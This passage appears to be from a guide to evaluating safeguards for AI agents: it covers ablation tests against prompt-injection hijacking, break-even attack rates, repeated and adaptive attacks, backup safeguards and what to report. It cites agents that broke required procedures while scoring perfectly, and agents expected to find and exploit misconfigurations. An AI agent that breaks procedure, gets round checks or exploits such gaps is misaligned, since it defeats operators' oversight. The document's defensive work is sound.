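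An agent can reach the correct final state and still break a rule along the way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on a customer-service benchmark and found agents that had broken the required procedure, for instance by doing sums themselves instead of calling the calculator. If a rule concerns how the agent must work, the scoring program has to check each step.

### Explaining every exception

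The reviewer's success on unauthorised payments is hard to explain if the two models share the same date error. Those cases also involve a date, since the manual forbids refunds for claims more than thirteen months old.

The explanation could be revised to say that models miscount by a day or two, which would make them get a 14-day deadline wrong but a thirteen-month one right. The published counts make this doubtful as a full account. The manual forbids three of the withdrawal situations that Huyut describes: a loan signed 15 days ago, a loan signed 30 days ago, and a mortgage. Each appears to account for 16 episodes per harness, and the agent processed 32 forbidden withdrawals with or without the reviewer, so at most half of them can be near misses at 15 days. Adding that models also misjudge whole months, or that mortgages are a separate problem, would make the explanation fit every result,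 but only because someone had adjusted it after each one.

The same thing happens when a team searches its results for groups of tasks in which a safeguard did well or badly. If it divides the tasks in enough ways, some groups will probably show a "significant" difference by chance, and the team can think up a reason for almost any of them.

A new explanation should therefore predict something about data that nobody used to create it. Huyut published the raw episodes, so anyone can count the failures at 15 and 30 days without running a model. That count could refute the near-miss idea, but confirming the broader date explanation requires new cases. The date explanation predicts that agents will fail on new rules with other deadlines, that they will do much better on equally complicated rules without deadlines, and that showing them the number of days will fix only the deadline failures. The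 team should register these predictions before it runs the test. If showing the number of days makes no difference, the date explanation has failed, and the team should report that before it proposes another.

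## Deciding whether to keep a safeguard and reporting the study

Suppose a study finds that a safeguard cuts attack success from 10% to 4% and lowers benign utility by 2 points. Two companies could believe both figures and still decide differently about keeping the safeguard, because they lose different amounts when an attack succeeds. The decision also depends on how often attackers try, how much is lost when an ordinary task fails, and who bears each loss. A study should therefore report its results separately from its recommendation, so that readers who face different losses can decide for themselves.

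### Dominance, limits and expected cost

One option dominates another if it is better on at least one metric and no worse on the rest, meaning that it passes the non-inferiority test on them. In Mou and colleagues' tests, for example, fewer attacks got through and the GPT-4o agent completed more tasks with feedback from TS-Guard than with feedback from ShieldAgent-THU, so TS-Guard was the better choice on those two metrics. Checking for dominance is a good way to discard options because it doesn't require deciding how much of one metric to trade for another. It rarely settles whether to install a safeguard at all, because nearly every safeguard adds some cost or delay.

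With a fixed limit, the team rules out every option that might cause more than a stated amount of harm and picks the best of the rest. This approach suits harms that are severe, irreversible or illegal. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. The upper end of the interval for the estimated harm has to be below the limit, so strict limits require many trials.

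Weighing failures by expected cost means multiplying how often each kind of failure happens by what it costs, then adding up the results. This works for frequent losses that a company can price and recover from, such as mistaken refunds. It doesn't work for a loss that could bankrupt the company, because it treats one loss of $1 million the same as a million losses of $1.

A team can use all three by applying its limits first, discarding dominated options, and comparing the expected costs of whatever remains.

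### The break-even attack rate

Suppose a company adds a reviewer model to an agent that pays invoices. The reviewer cuts attack success from 10% to 4%, lowers benign utility by 2 percentage points and costs $0.02 a task. A successful attack costs $10,000 and a failed ordinary task costs $5. All figures are invented.

If one task in 5,000 is an attack, then over 5,000 tasks the reviewer:

- saves $600 on average, because it lowers the chance of a $10,000 loss by 6 points
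- loses about $500, because about 100 more ordinary tasks fail
- costs $100 to run

The savings equal the costs, so the reviewer pays for itself only if more than about 1 task in 5,000 is an attack. If *q* is the share of tasks that are attacks and *c* is the cut in attack success, the net gain per task in dollars is:

10,000*cq* − 5 × 0.02(1 − *q*) − 0.02

With 200 attacks in each arm, the 95% interval for the cut would run from about 1 to 11 points. The break-even point is about 1 attack in 830 tasks if the true cut is 1 point, and about 1 in 9,200 if it is 11 points. Here is the net gain per 1,000 tasks:

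| Share of tasks that are attacks | Cut of 1 point | Cut of 6 points | Cut of 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | +$380 | +$2,880 | +$5,380 |
| 1 in 2,000 | −$70 | +$180 | +$430 |
| 1 in 20,000 | −$115 | −$90 | −$65 |

At an attack rate of 1 in 200, the reviewer saves more than it costs for every value in the interval, and at 1 in 20,000 it does so for none of them. The company needs a better estimate of the cut only if the attack rate is between those two.

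The loss of benign utility is also uncertain. If it is anywhere from 0 to 4 points, the break-even point for a 6-point cut ranges from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 2,700. The attack rate may be the least certain number, because the company can count only the attacks it noticed.

The online shop loses $90 when an attack succeeds. With 1,000 attacks and 50,000 ordinary requests a year, the same reviewer would save the shop $5,400 and cost it $6,020. The shop should therefore leave the reviewer out, even though about one request in 51 is an attack.

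### Repeated attempts and unequal harms

An average success rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over ten attempts, the 4% rate with the reviewer becomes 34%, and the 10% rate without it becomes 65%. The reviewer prevents 60% of successes when each attacker tries once, but when each tries ten times, it protects only about half of the targets that would otherwise be compromised.

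This can change the break-even point. Suppose every attacker makes ten attempts on the same account and only the first success costs $10,000. The reviewer then saves about $3,160 per attacker, compared with $6,000 if every success cost $10,000. The reviewer pays for itself only if more than about 1 task in 2,600 is an attack.

In practice, repeated attempts aren't fully independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US standards agency NIST, reports 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks. With repetition, average attack success rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once, so some attacks must have failed all 25 times.

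An attacker who adapts can do much better than one who repeats the same text. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the NIST team wrote new attacks for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks not used to develop the attacks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. Teams running an ablation should therefore measure success over several attempts in both arms, and let testers adapt their attacks to the safeguard.

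An average success rate also hides differences in harm. The five malicious tasks in the NIST test ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Suppose half of the attacks on a company are harmless and half are expensive. A safeguard that cuts success on the harmless attacks from 16% to 4% and leaves it at 4% on the expensive ones lowers the average from 10% to 4% but saves the company no money. The team should calculate the expected cost separately for each kind of attack.

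### Harms that are hard to price

When a team can't estimate the cost of a harm, it can calculate the cost at which its decision would change. If only 1 task in 50,000 is an attack, the invoice reviewer saves more than it costs when a successful attack costs more than about $100,000. The company can justify keeping the reviewer even if it doesn't know whether a serious breach would cost $300,000 or $3 million, because both are well above $100,000.

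Comparing plausible prices with the break-even point doesn't help if they lie on both sides of it, or if the decision shouldn't be based on a price. For example, if the shop's agent sends a customer's home address to a stalker, the customer suffers the harm, while the shop saves the cost of the safeguard. A fixed limit is better here.

If no practical test can show that a safeguard meets the limit, the team can take away the agent's ability to cause the harm. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, describes one such proposal. An agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, reads material that an attacker could have written, and can send messages out, so no agent should have all three. The shop's agent, for example, could look up addresses but have no tool for sending them. This makes the agent less useful, but the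 protection no longer depends on a model recognising every attack.

### What to do after a mixed result

| Decision | Pattern that supports it |
|---|---|
| Keep | The safeguard meets every limit and pays for itself across the whole interval |
| Drop | It doesn't pay for itself even at the favourable end of the interval, or it breaks a limit and the team sees no way to repair it |
| Revise | It prevents harm, but its losses have a cause that the team can identify and fix |
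| Apply only to certain tasks or models | Its benefits and losses fall in different groups, and the harness can tell the groups apart before the agent acts |
| Collect more data | The interval includes both results that favour keeping it and results that favour dropping it, and a wrong decision would cost more than the extra testing |

The shop's permission check may be worth revising, because it refused a valid refund to a replacement card and an engineer can add that card to the rule. The revised check would be a new safeguard, though, so it would need to be tested on new tasks.

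Limiting a safeguard to certain tasks can save a lot of money. If every attack on the invoice agent arrives in a scanned document, and scans make up a tenth of its tasks, the company can run the reviewer only on scans. It keeps the whole benefit for a tenth of the cost, and the break-even point falls to 1 attack in 50,000 tasks. But attackers may switch to another kind of document once they notice. If the team found the group of tasks by searching the results, it also needs to run a new test before limiting the safeguard to that group.

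Whether to collect more data depends on how much the agent is used. If 1 task in 2,000 is an attack and the true cut is only 1 point, keeping the reviewer wastes $70 per 1,000 tasks. A company with a million tasks a year would lose $70,000 and should probably run a larger test. A company with 10,000 tasks would lose $700, which may be less than the test would cost. In the meantime, it makes sense to leave the safeguard on if a successful attack is harder to undo than a blocked task.

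### Keeping a safeguard as a backup

Engineers often argue that a seemingly redundant safeguard should stay in case another one fails. In the earlier example of overlapping safeguards, the shop's reviewer lowered violations by 2 points when the permission check was working and by 11 when it was off. Someone who looks only at the 2 points will underestimate how much the reviewer helps when the permission check fails.

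How much this matters depends on how often the check fails. If it is off for a random 1% of episodes, the reviewer's average benefit rises only from 2 points to 2.09. The argument is much stronger if a faulty update could disable the check for a month, or if an attacker could find out when it is off. Agents may also find such gaps themselves. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that three US agencies advised organisations in October 2026 to expect highly capable agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

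Critics reply that nobody should count on a backup without testing it while the other safeguard is failing. Switching the check off in an experiment reproduces only one kind of failure, so the shop should test at least three:

- The check approves everything, as it might after a faulty update.
- The check crashes or times out, and the harness has to decide what happens to the payment.
- The check works normally, but an attack gets past it.

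The reviewer may do well in one of these tests and badly in another. With the check off, it stops 11 of every 20 violations, but it stops only 2 of every 8 that get past a working check. It is therefore a reasonable backup if the check goes down, but a poor one for attacks that the check misses.

Human approval needs the same kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through approval requests without reading them may create only an illusion of oversight. The shop could switch off the check in a test system, mix a few forbidden refunds with ordinary ones, and count how many of the forbidden ones its employees approve.

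A backup can also break unnoticed because it is rarely used. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices call for a shutdown policy covering monitor outages and checks that every containment layer works before agents restart. The practices are for organisations that train and test very capable agents, but a smaller company could run the same checks after each update. If a safeguard fails its test as a backup, the team should judge it only by what it adds to the working system.

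### What to report

This list covers what a reader needs to check a safeguard ablation and use it for another decision. The example entries are invented and describe the invoice reviewer.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Every arm run | No reviewer; reviewer; a stricter reviewer, which the team abandoned after 40 episodes because of a bug |
| Meaning of "off" | The harness skips the reviewer and carries out each proposed action |
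| Versions | The exact model and settings for the agent, reviewer and judge; the harness version; the dates of the runs |
| Denominators | 20 of 200 attacks succeeded without the reviewer and 8 of 200 with it, with one run per attack and no crashes |
| Intervals | Attack success fell by 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11) |
| How often each safeguard fired | The reviewer checked 1,450 actions and blocked 38, including 9 that the rules allow |
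| Predictions beside results | Predicted a fall of at least 5 points; observed 6 (1 to 11), so the result is inconclusive |
| Deviations from the plan | After seeing the results, the team replaced three attacks that could never have worked; with the original three, the fall is 5 points |

Official guidance covers part of this list. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to report the test's purpose and method, the model or system version and its settings, confidence intervals, and limitations. It doesn't ask how a component was switched off or how often it acted, presumably because the guidance is about testing whole models and systems.

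Its advice on intervals also needs adapting, because an ablation should report the interval for the difference between arms. ISED suggests that two models scoring 83 and 87 out of 100 may not really differ, because their intervals overlap. But when two arms are run on the same tasks, their intervals can overlap even if the difference is real. In the earlier paired comparison on 200 tasks, the difference was significant although the two arms' intervals overlap (about 11% to 21% and 7% to 15%).

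*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the shared advice of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It does not cover safeguard testing, agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, but its advice on changing a test partway through applies here too. Evaluators should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a similar rule for deviations from a preregistered plan.

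In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the guide covers agent systems as well as language models. Researchers at Princeton University support its suggestions to publish results for individual tasks and transcripts of the runs. When they analyzed transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the range of severity. Both would be useful additions, since an attack success rate of 4% doesn't show whether the successful attacks sent harmless emails or stole files.

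ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which for a safeguard would include having built it.

Publishing the details of successful attacks would help attackers, so ISED recommends sharing them only with developers or other trusted parties who can fix the problem. It also advises keeping part of the test set private, because later models may train on anything public. The company could publish the number of attacks and the results for each kind, give the full attack texts to the model's developer, and keep some unused attacks for its next test.
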